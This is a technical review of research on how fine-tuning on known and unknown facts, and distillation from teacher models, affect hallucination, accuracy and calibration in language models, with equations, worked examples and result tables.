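Most later work builds on the method in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The study used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and closed-book questions from EntityQuestions, which the model had to answer from memory.

The researchers developed a procedure called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to find out which facts the model already knew. They asked the model each question in ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They compared the resulting 170 answers per question with the reference answer.

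| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

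The Unknown category seems reliable, since fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly.

SliCK resembles sampling confidence, but it counts how many sampled answers are correct rather than how many agree with each other. The reference answer for Benedict is Hubbard County. If a model answered "Louisiana" all 170 times, its sampling confidence would be 1, but SliCK would still classify the question as Unknown. The Unknown category therefore includes both facts the model is unsure about and facts it is confidently wrong about.

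### Slow learning, then more errors

Gekhman and colleagues used training sets of 6,142 examples each and varied only the share of Unknown ones. They removed any overlap in names and answers between the training and test sets, so learning new facts could not directly help a model on the test, and any change in accuracy had to come from how well it used what it already knew. They trained each model for 50 epochs, by which time it had learned every example. They took the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth, as the early-stopping point.

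The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. Training for 50 epochs made them harmful. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at early stopping to 38.8 percent after 50 epochs, and larger shares of unknown examples led to larger drops. Models trained only on known examples hardly declined over the same period, so the length of training alone did not cause the loss.

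A linear regression on results from all epochs and training sets gave

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and each $N$ counts the examples of that kind that the model has learned so far. For a set that is half Unknown, learning all the unknown examples should cost $8.3 \times 0.5 = 4.15$ points, close to the 4.2 points that the model actually lost. The regression explained 86 percent of the variance in accuracy. It is less exact at the extremes, where it predicts 28.6 percent for a model that has learned a set of only Unknown examples, compared with a measured 25.8.

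Training on one category at a time shows where the losses occur. The table gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After 50 epochs on Unknown examples, the model failed on more than 40 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly with all ten prompts. Early stopping prevented nearly all of this damage. The best training examples were the MaybeKnown ones, which were not the most familiar but taught the model to answer questions it had previously answered inconsistently.

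The harm also spread to other kinds of questions. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are located could increase errors about who founded a company. Unknown examples lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on seven kinds of questions absent from the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds in the training data.

For all of these results, Gekhman and colleagues scored answers by exact match with the reference and did not measure the fine-tuned models' confidence. If sampling confidence on the HighlyKnown questions had fallen with accuracy to about 0.56, the model would have become less accurate but stayed calibrated. Running SliCK's 170 samples again after training and counting how many agreed would have shown whether confidence fell this way.

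### Newer models and the cause of the errors

Experiments on newer open models have found the same increase in errors. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models for one epoch on 1,920 facts. Llama 3 8B got 83.5 percent of the best-known test questions right after training on facts it had never completed correctly, compared with 93.2 percent after training on the best-known facts. The gap was wider for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.1 and 89.8 percent. These gaps of 10 and 18 points appeared after only one epoch, whereas the gap in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment was 3 points at early stopping, so training for few epochs does not always prevent harm.

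The overall share of unknown facts in the training set may matter less than how they are distributed across kinds of facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, university and major). They first taught some of these facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and new facts. When all the facts about one attribute were new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts severely reduced accuracy if the training set contained no known facts about the same attribute. If it did contain some, accuracy fell only gradually until the new facts dominated. Gekhman and colleagues could not have seen this difference, because they kept the share of unknown facts the same for every kind of question.

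The errors have two main explanations. Schulman's is that the model learns a habit of answering when it doesn't know the facts. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation in 2024 because the harm spread to unrelated questions. The other explanation is interference, in which storing a new fact damages old facts that the network represents in similar ways. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue for interference in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

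They first repeated the basic experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. A million name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers never cost more than 4 points. With 10,000 places of each kind, the loss also grew step by step with the similarity between the invented names and real cities in the model's internal representations:

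| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern by treating the network as a memory that links each subject to an answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the logit of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by roughly

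$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the internal representations of the two subjects, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the directions for the answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two names' representations. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once it gives Greece a higher probability than Italy. The equation predicts which names do more harm, but not exactly how many points are lost.

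The experiment is strong evidence that the harm does not depend only on the number of unknown facts, but a learned habit could still be the cause. A model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name and to treat code-like identifiers separately, and this habit would also spread more to similar names. Better evidence for interference is that the internal representations of real places drifted by about 11 percent during training on name-like places but only 5 percent during training on identifiers.

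Researchers also disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on new facts attended less to the name in the question, and that errors increased as this attention fell. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned almost none of the new facts and kept 93 percent accuracy on the old ones when they trained only its attention layers. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, did as much damage as training the whole model. The feed-forward layers are therefore the more likely source of the damage, and the weaker attention may be a result of changes in those layers.

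Kaplan and colleagues also tested ordinary instruction data by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, but only 2.6 points below the base model. Typical instruction tuning may therefore do much less harm than training on data with a high concentration of unknown facts.

The three replications measured accuracy, and Ye and colleagues also measured how far the token probabilities moved from the base model's, but none of them compared confidence with accuracy. If the interference account is right, the probability of "Italy" should fall before "Greece" overtakes it, so confidence might fall along with accuracy on many questions. After "Greece" has overtaken it, further training could make the model confident in the wrong answer.

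### Falling back on a learned guess

Whether an error is confident depends on what the model does when it lacks the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it falls back on a guess learned from the unfamiliar examples in its training data. During SFT, a model struggles to connect unfamiliar questions with their answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. The best guess that ignores the question is

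$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} -\log P(y_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples. Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, the solution is simply the share of each answer in that set.

Suppose 100 of the training questions ask what music an unfamiliar artist plays, and the answers are rock 70 times, jazz 20 times and folk 10 times. The model's best guess is to assign a probability of 0.7 to rock, 0.2 to jazz and 0.1 to folk. Asked about another unfamiliar artist, it would answer "rock" with a confidence of 0.7. If 70 percent of the new artists play rock, this confidence is calibrated, even though the model knows nothing about them. If only 30 percent do, the overconfidence gap is 0.40.

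Skewed answers in the training data can therefore make a model overconfident, while varied answers should make its guesses uncertain. For example, if 100 training questions ask for the name of an artist's spouse and every answer is different, the model's best guess is to give each name a probability of 0.01, and repeated samples would name different people.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 2 7B on MMLU. They treated a question as less familiar when the pretrained model gave the right option a lower probability. They fine-tuned one model on examples whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. They fine-tuned a second on a set where the familiar examples had the same even spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved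 towards equal probabilities for the four letters and the second towards 50 percent each for B and C, whichever letter was right.

They plotted these probabilities but did not compute a calibration error. If both models had fallen back completely and the correct test answers were spread evenly over the four letters, the first model would have a confidence of 0.25 and be right 25 percent of the time. The second would be right equally often but have a confidence of 0.50, so the skew in its training answers alone would make it overconfident by 0.25.

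A second test used open-ended questions from TriviaQA. One model was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. Another was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. A third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and it gave the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. How a model responds to unfamiliar questions therefore depends on which training examples are labeled "I don't know", not only on how many.

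The model's fallback was different after reinforcement learning, which favours responses with the highest average reward. With a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions, but it guessed when abstaining also scored −3.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, found what may be an extreme case of falling back. They used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know, then tested it on about 21,000 questions, with ten prompts for each. After training on only ten unknown facts, the number of different answers fell from 48,136 to 22,804, and the model answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. Such a model could have high sampling confidence on questions it knew nothing about. But the collapse may be specific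 to very small training sets, because the variety of answers matched its original level after training on 100 unknown facts.

The starting model declined to answer about 15 percent of the questions, and the trained models almost never declined. Pletenev and colleagues describe the trained models as more confident, but they counted refusals, which are a matter of wording. Unfamiliar facts were probably not the main cause of the drop, because refusals also disappeared when the training set contained one unknown fact and ten well-known ones. Every training example gave an answer, which is enough to teach a model to stop declining.

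They also repeated the SliCK-style sorting after training. When the training set contained 500 unknown and 500 well-known facts, the trained model never got right 802 of the 2,732 facts that the original model always got right. In 23 percent of these cases, the new answer was one of the answers to the unknown training questions. Some of this overlap is chance, because many questions share an answer such as London. The figures do not show whether the model repeated one wrong answer or gave several, so they do not measure its sampling confidence.

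*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) gives more direct evidence that new facts raise the probability of wrong answers. After a model learned one of 1,320 unusual texts, keywords from that text became more probable in unrelated contexts. The keywords' probability before training predicted the size of this effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) similarly proposes that some hallucinations occur because SFT makes a model more confident in answering one training question with the answer to another. Both works concern the probability of particular wrong answers, not calibration over a whole set of questions.

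### Overconfidence about people the model has never seen

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, came closer to measuring calibration by using facts for which the ideal confidence is known. They trained a small transformer (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. A model that has never seen a person can do no better than predict the overall distribution of each attribute. Its expected loss is the entropy of that distribution, which they call the no-knowledge baseline. An average loss above this baseline on unseen people means the model is making specific predictions without any basis.

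Suppose there are 100 equally common employers, so the baseline loss is $\log 100 = 4.61$. A model that gives one employer a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly among the other 99 has an expected loss of 5.24 on unseen people. It is right 1 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.5.

Training went through three phases. The model first learned the overall distribution of each attribute, then its loss stayed at the baseline, and finally it began to learn facts about individuals. Shortly after it began learning these facts, its loss on 16,000 unseen people rose above the baseline as it became overconfident about them. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, so its confidence remained a partial guide to which answers it knew.

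This result suggests a limit to Kang and colleagues' account. At the baseline, the model guessed as they describe, based only on how common each answer was. It stopped doing so for unseen people once it had learned to link individual names to facts. A fine-tuned model may likewise fall back on common answers only until it has memorized its unfamiliar examples, which took many epochs in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the test with B and C at successive epochs would show whether the model still falls back on common answers after it has memorized those examples.

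Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its knowledge about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. The loss grew with the number of new people. Replay, which mixes old biographies into the new training data, reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people who appeared rarely in the original data caused no collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

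During the collapse, the loss on the original people rose nearly to the no-knowledge baseline, although the model still got some of their attributes right. Those correct predictions should have kept the loss below the baseline, so confident errors on others in the group probably offset them. If so, fine-tuning made the model both less accurate and badly overconfident.

Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a simple network without attention layers reproduced the collapse. This again suggests that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers. But the experiment does not establish that SFT causes overconfidence in large models, because the model was tiny, its facts were random, and its overconfidence about unseen people arose in pretraining. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) did measure calibration in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, which was better calibrated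 after fine-tuning on unknown data than on known data.

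## Facts the model already knows: a second route to overconfidence

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* found that models became overconfident when they trained on questions they could already answer. Familiar facts are therefore not a safe choice for calibration, even if fine-tuning on unfamiliar ones makes a model wrong more often.

The main experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. The researchers sorted the questions with SliCK and kept only the two extremes, HighlyKnown ("known") and Unknown. They built six training sets of equal size, with unknown-to-known ratios of 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5. After fine-tuning the model on each set, they tested it on held-out OpenBookQA questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA (maths word problems).

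Accuracy followed no regular trend across the six sets, but ECE rose with the share of known questions on all three tests. Even raising that share from zero to one in five increased ECE. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. It also appeared on MedMCQA, a medical exam that the researchers turned into open-ended questions, so it does not depend on answer options.

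### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy stops

When Llama 3 8B trained on known questions, its accuracy on OpenBookQA levelled off after about 200 steps, while its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, so the gap between them stayed small.

Training on known questions also harmed discrimination. The model's average confidence ended up above 85 percent for both right and wrong answers. At step 600 its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Temperature scaling could lower the known-question model's confidence, but it would do little to improve its AUROC.

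In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie and colleagues found a related pattern in an image classifier. They divided the images by how confident an early checkpoint was about them. With further training, the classifier's confidence on the low-confidence images rose until it nearly matched its confidence on the others.

Ordinary training data can have much the same effect as a set of known questions. After standard fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, without sorting the questions, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 84.8 percent and an ECE of 11.2 points on that test, and an accuracy of 73.5 percent and an ECE of 23.4 points on psychology questions from MMLU. On these and five other tests, accuracy and ECE added up to between 96 and 98 percent. If the model was overconfident throughout, that sum is its mean confidence, so its confidence hardly varied with the difficulty of the test.

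### Why known questions keep changing the model

Each training step raises the logit of the right answer in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives that answer. The increase shrinks as $p_y$ grows but reaches zero only when $p_y = 1$, so training on a question keeps changing the model long after it has learned the right answer.

Training can lower the loss on many known questions at once by enlarging all the logits. The table shows how doubling every logit affects three questions with two options each.

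| Question | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known training question, right option | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| Unknown training question, right option | 0.05 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 5.89 |
| Test question, wrong option that the model picks | 0.80 | 0.94 | – | – |

Doubling the logits lowers the loss on the known question and raises it on the unknown one. On the test question, the model picks the same wrong option as before, but with more confidence. Doubling the logits is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5. It is a simple case of sharpening, which shifts probability towards the answers a model already favours.

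The idea that cross-entropy inflates logits in this way comes from work on image classifiers. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) tracked a network over 350 epochs of training. By epoch 300 it classified every training image correctly, but further training moved some images into the highest confidence band. The loss on test images had been rising since epoch 150, entirely because of images the network misclassified. In a second experiment, they used a two-parameter model with 10 percent of the labels flipped. Its weights kept growing, and nearly all its errors had a confidence above 90 percent.

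Those image classifiers were trained from scratch and needed time to fit their training data. A language model trained on questions it can already answer gets almost all of them right from the start, as the classifiers did only by the end of training, so further training mostly raises its confidence.

This account explains the two ends of the range better than the middle. For the questions in the table, slightly scaling up the logits lowers the loss on the known question at a rate of 0.22 and raises it on the unknown one at a rate of 2.80. One unknown question therefore offsets about 13 known ones. In the 4:1 set, the unknown questions should have prevented nearly all the inflation, at least at first, but ECE was already higher than with unknown questions alone.

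The account also implies that unknown questions protect against overconfidence only until the model learns their answers. After that, training on them pushes its confidence towards 1, as training on any other question does. The published accuracy and confidence curves end at step 600, which is about 1,200 training examples at the listed batch size of 2. That may be too few for the effect to show.

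### Sorting changes what the loss can learn

Part of the effect may come from the sorting. In a training set of known questions, the option the model favours is always right, so a proper loss is minimised by a confidence of 1, the true frequency in the data. If the model keeps that confidence on test questions and gets 85 percent of them right, it is overconfident by 0.15. An unsorted set would include some questions the model gets wrong, which would lower its confidence.

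Selecting unknown questions has the opposite effect, particularly in multiple choice. A model that guessed evenly among four options would have a probability of only about $10^{-20}$ of getting all 160 of SliCK's sampled answers for a question wrong. The unknown questions in OpenBookQA must therefore mostly be ones where the model strongly preferred a wrong option, apart from any with a mistake in the answer key. Training on these questions teaches the model that the option it prefers can be wrong.

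The improvement in calibration might therefore come from correcting confident errors and have little to do with new knowledge. On open-ended questions, a model can also miss the answer every time by making varied guesses. But the MedMCQA result doesn't rule out the correction of confident errors as the explanation, since the unknown questions could include both confident errors and varied wrong guesses.

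### Lower accuracy and lower calibration error

The apparent conflict with Gekhman and colleagues arises partly because they measured only accuracy. Suppose two copies of a model train on different data and then answer the same 100 questions, and each copy is equally confident in all its answers.

| Training data | Right answers | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | 80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.183 |
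| Half unknown | 74 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.194 |

Adding unknown facts reduces the number of right answers by six and removes most of the calibration error, so the unknown facts look harmful if only accuracy is measured and helpful if only ECE is. The Brier score, which reflects both, slightly favours the known data here. Rescaling could also lower the first model's confidence to 0.80 and its Brier score to 0.160, but it could not recover the six answers the second model lost. The case for unknown data is stronger if they also improve discrimination, as the AUROC of 0.85 suggests.

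The choice of test questions could change which model appears more overconfident. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on facts the models had known before fine-tuning. If both of their models had a confidence of 0.96, the one trained on known facts (96 percent right) would be calibrated, and the one trained on a half-unknown mix (78 percent right) would be overconfident by 0.18. The tests in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* included questions the model had never been able to answer, and high confidence on those questions is overconfidence.

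### Format, starting model and training length

Task format is another possible explanation, since Gekhman and colleagues used short answers and the OpenBookQA experiment used multiple choice. But training on unknown facts can also lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on exam questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, mixed with general instruction data. Models trained on questions they could already answer scored an average of 11.3 points higher on similar questions than models trained on questions they had got wrong. On MMLU, the advantage averaged 14.6 points within the training subject and 10.2 points outside it.

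A third training set points to a possible reason. It contained the same questions the model had got wrong, but with the model's own wrong answers as labels. These false labels gave higher accuracy than the correct ones in 45 of 48 comparisons. After training on medical questions, Llama 2 13B scored 51.0 percent on MMLU questions from other subjects with the false labels and 35.8 percent with the correct ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when it leaves the model's existing knowledge intact. When every label contradicts the model's first choice, the model can lower its loss by learning to give less probability to whichever option it would otherwise choose. This would reduce both accuracy and confidence, though Ren and colleagues did not measure confidence.

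The three studies also differ in their starting models and in how long they trained:

| Study | Questions | Starting model | Training | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Short answer | Base | Up to 50 epochs | Accuracy |
| Ren and colleagues | Multiple choice | Base | 3 epochs | Accuracy |
| *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* | Mostly multiple choice | Instruction-tuned | 600 steps in the published curves | Accuracy and ECE |

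Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident before any further training, so data that lower their confidence can improve their calibration. If a base model is already calibrated, training it on questions it can't answer could make it underconfident, which also raises ECE. None of these studies tested that.

Training length explains some of the difference between short-answer and multiple-choice results. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a training set with the natural mix of categories, 36 percent of it Unknown, gave 43.5 percent accuracy at the early stopping point, almost the same as the 43.6 percent from the best set. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on old facts began to fall only after the first epoch or two and stopped falling once the model had learned the new ones. A short training run could therefore improve calibration before most of the loss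 in accuracy occurs.

Differences in measures and training length are enough to reconcile the results of *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* with those of Gekhman and colleagues. They do not explain why three epochs of training on unknown questions lowered accuracy so much for Ren and colleagues, when accuracy showed no regular decline in the OpenBookQA experiment. Differences in the starting models could explain this, as could the gentler LoRA updates in the OpenBookQA runs. It is also unclear whether the better calibration would last until the model had memorized the unknown answers.

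An extension of Kaplan and colleagues' experiment could settle most of this. Their design compares training on known facts with training on a mix of facts, half of them unknown. The new experiment would add a set of only unknown facts and ask about every fact in both short-answer and multiple-choice form. Researchers would train a base model and its instruction-tuned version until each had memorized all the facts, and after every epoch they would record accuracy, ECE and AUROC on test questions the model could already answer and on test questions not sorted by prior knowledge.

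An experiment would need to separate unknown facts on which the model's sampled answers vary from those on which they agree on a wrong answer. If only the second kind improved calibration, the benefit would come from correcting confident errors. If both kinds helped at first but the advantage disappeared once the model had memorized them, training on unknown facts would only delay overconfidence, and it would have made the model less accurate by then.

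## Distillation from a teacher: what text and probabilities pass on

The experiments on known and unknown facts trained models on one reference answer per question. A teacher model can supply more information because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. A student trained on those probabilities can learn how uncertain the teacher is, but it can also learn the teacher's overconfidence.

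### Two losses for the same question

At each point $c$ in the text, text distillation applies the ordinary SFT loss to one token that the teacher samples from its distribution $q$. Distillation on probabilities compares the whole of $q$ with the student's distribution $\pi_\theta$:

$$\ell_{\text{prob}} = \tau^2 \sum_{a \in V} q_\tau(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{q_\tau(a \mid c)}{\pi_{\theta,\tau}(a \mid c)}.$$

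Here $q_\tau$ and $\pi_{\theta,\tau}$ are the two models' distributions after their logits are divided by a distillation temperature $\tau$. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the gradients at a similar size when $\tau$ changes. Developers average the loss over all positions in the text and often add some of the ordinary SFT loss.

Suppose the teacher gives four options the probabilities in the second column below. The other columns show what a student would learn if it perfectly matched each of four variants of the signal.

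| Option | Teacher | Text sampled at temperature 1 | Text sampled at temperature 0.5 | Teacher alone softened, T = 2 | Only the top two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

A student trained on text sampled at temperature 1 learns the teacher's probabilities, but only after many samples. If the student starts at 0.25 for every option, one step on the teacher's probabilities (with $\tau = 1$) raises the logit of A by 0.35, leaves B unchanged, and lowers C and D by 0.15 and 0.20. One step on the written answer "A" raises A by 0.75 and lowers each of the other three by 0.25, even though the teacher gives B a higher probability than D.

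If the developers sample at a lower temperature, the student learns the wrong probabilities even from many samples. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher writes "A" 83 percent of the time. If its original probability of 0.60 was calibrated, the student becomes overconfident by 0.23. If the teacher always writes its most probable answer, the student becomes overconfident by 0.40. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) found a corresponding effect in pretraining, where students of a low-entropy teacher wrote sharper and less varied text. Keeping only the teacher's correct answers also shifts the average, much as filtering does when a model trains on its own answers.

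The distillation loss divides both models' logits by the temperature $\tau$, so a student that matches the teacher at $\tau = 2$ also matches it at $\tau = 1$, and in use it gives A a probability of 0.60. Raising $\tau$ is therefore different from softening only the teacher's probabilities. It only changes which mismatches count most when the student can't match the teacher everywhere. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested values from 0.5 to 10 in pretraining, on students with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and found the lowest cross-entropy on real text at $\tau = 1$.

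### Shortened lists of probabilities

Storing a teacher's full distributions is expensive. According to Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, the probabilities for a trillion tokens would take up 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. A common economy is to keep only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position, and this alone can make a student overconfident. If $S$ is the sum of the probabilities kept, the gradient for the logit of a kept token $a$ is

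$$S\,\pi_\theta(a \mid c) - q(a \mid c),$$

which is zero at $\pi_\theta(a \mid c) = q(a \mid c)/S$. Keeping only A and B in the example gives $S = 0.85$, so the student moves towards 0.71 for A instead of 0.60. This happens whether or not the developers rescale the stored probabilities to sum to one.

Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect by pretraining students with 300 million parameters on web text. The teacher had 3 billion parameters and was almost perfectly calibrated.

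| Teacher probabilities used | Student's ECE |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7% |
| Top 50 | 2.2% |
| Top 12 | 4.7% |
| Top 3 | 10.6% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | 0.8% |

For the last row, they drew tokens repeatedly from the teacher's distribution and used each token's share of the draws as its target. The expected share equals the teacher's probability, so on average the top token's target is not inflated. Even with an average of only 2.4 different tokens per position, the ECE was 1.0 percent. Another remedy kept the top 50 tokens and added one entry for the combined probability of all the others, which reduced the ECE from 2.2 to 0.4 percent.

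Training on teacher text sampled at temperature 1 is the extreme case of this method, with a single draw per position, so these results suggest that a student can learn calibrated probabilities from text alone, given enough of it. Pretraining provides billions of positions, but an SFT run may make several passes over a few thousand questions. The student can then memorize the one answer it saw for each question, as it can with reference labels.

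### An overconfident teacher

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that confidence errors pass from teacher to student. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the test was AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five options each. The student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a classifier with 86 million parameters that outputs a probability for each option and writes no text.

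They compared soft labels from the teacher's own option probabilities with soft labels from a probe, a small network that they trained on the correct answers to predict the right option from the teacher's internal activations. Both students trained for three passes at a distillation temperature of 2, with a weight of 0.7 on the soft labels and 0.3 on the correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
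|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 44.7% | 74.5% | 29.8 points |
| Student of the teacher | 26.6% | 48% | 21 points |
| Probe | 50.3% | 52% | 2 points |
| Student of the probe | 29.4% | 35.5% | 6.1 points |

The two students differed far more in confidence than in accuracy, so the choice of soft labels clearly mattered. But the result does not show that all of the first student's overconfidence came from the teacher. The calibration comparison leaves out a third student, which was trained on the correct answers alone and was 29.3 percent accurate. Its confidence would show how much overconfidence arises without a teacher. The probe also had an advantage over the teacher besides its access to the activations, because it had learned from the correct answers and the teacher had not.

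The task was also too hard for these students. Guessing among five options gives 20 percent accuracy, and all of the students scored close to that. A student that gave every option a probability of 0.2 would have been nearly calibrated. Repeating the experiment on a task that the student can learn would tell us more about distillation in practice.

Fine-tuning the teacher on the task raised the teacher's accuracy to 52.3 percent but raised the student's accuracy only from 26.6 to 27.8 percent.

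### Why a calibrated teacher can have an overconfident student

A student that reproduced a calibrated teacher's probabilities on every question would choose the same answers and be equally well calibrated. Small students can't do this, and their confidence on new questions depends on how they fail to match the teacher.

Suppose the teacher can distinguish two equally common kinds of question, but the student cannot. The teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 on the first kind, reverses these probabilities on the second, and is right 90 percent of the time. With unlimited fresh questions, the student learns to give each option 0.5 and is right half the time, so it is less accurate than the teacher but still calibrated.

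With a small training set and repeated passes, the student can instead memorize which training questions got 0.9 for A and which got 0.9 for B. It learns to be 90 percent confident without learning what justifies that confidence. If it carries this confidence over to new questions, it is still right only half the time, which gives an overconfidence gap of 0.40. Training on the teacher's probabilities limits the overconfidence somewhat, because a student that memorized one-hot labels would move towards a confidence of 1.

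*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) compared the student's and teacher's confidence example by example. In most of its language experiments, the student was even more confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher was confident. This happened even when the two had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity can't be the only cause. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, compares a large teacher with a small student and concludes that distillation passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

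### Calibrating the teacher first

If confidence errors can pass from teacher to student, correcting the teacher before distillation is an obvious step. The main evidence for doing so comes from classifiers, some of it only from image classifiers.

In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled each of 17 image classifiers into two students on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The teacher's calibration error explained 92 and 90 percent of the variance in the two students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68 and 56 percent. Their measure of calibration error also counts the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one. The teachers also differed in architecture, so this correlation doesn't establish a cause. Softening the teachers' probabilities with a temperature above 1 is a better test because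 it leaves the teachers' accuracy unchanged. It raised the students' accuracy in all six teacher-student pairs with similar architectures, by 0.1 to 1.0 points with the standard distillation loss.

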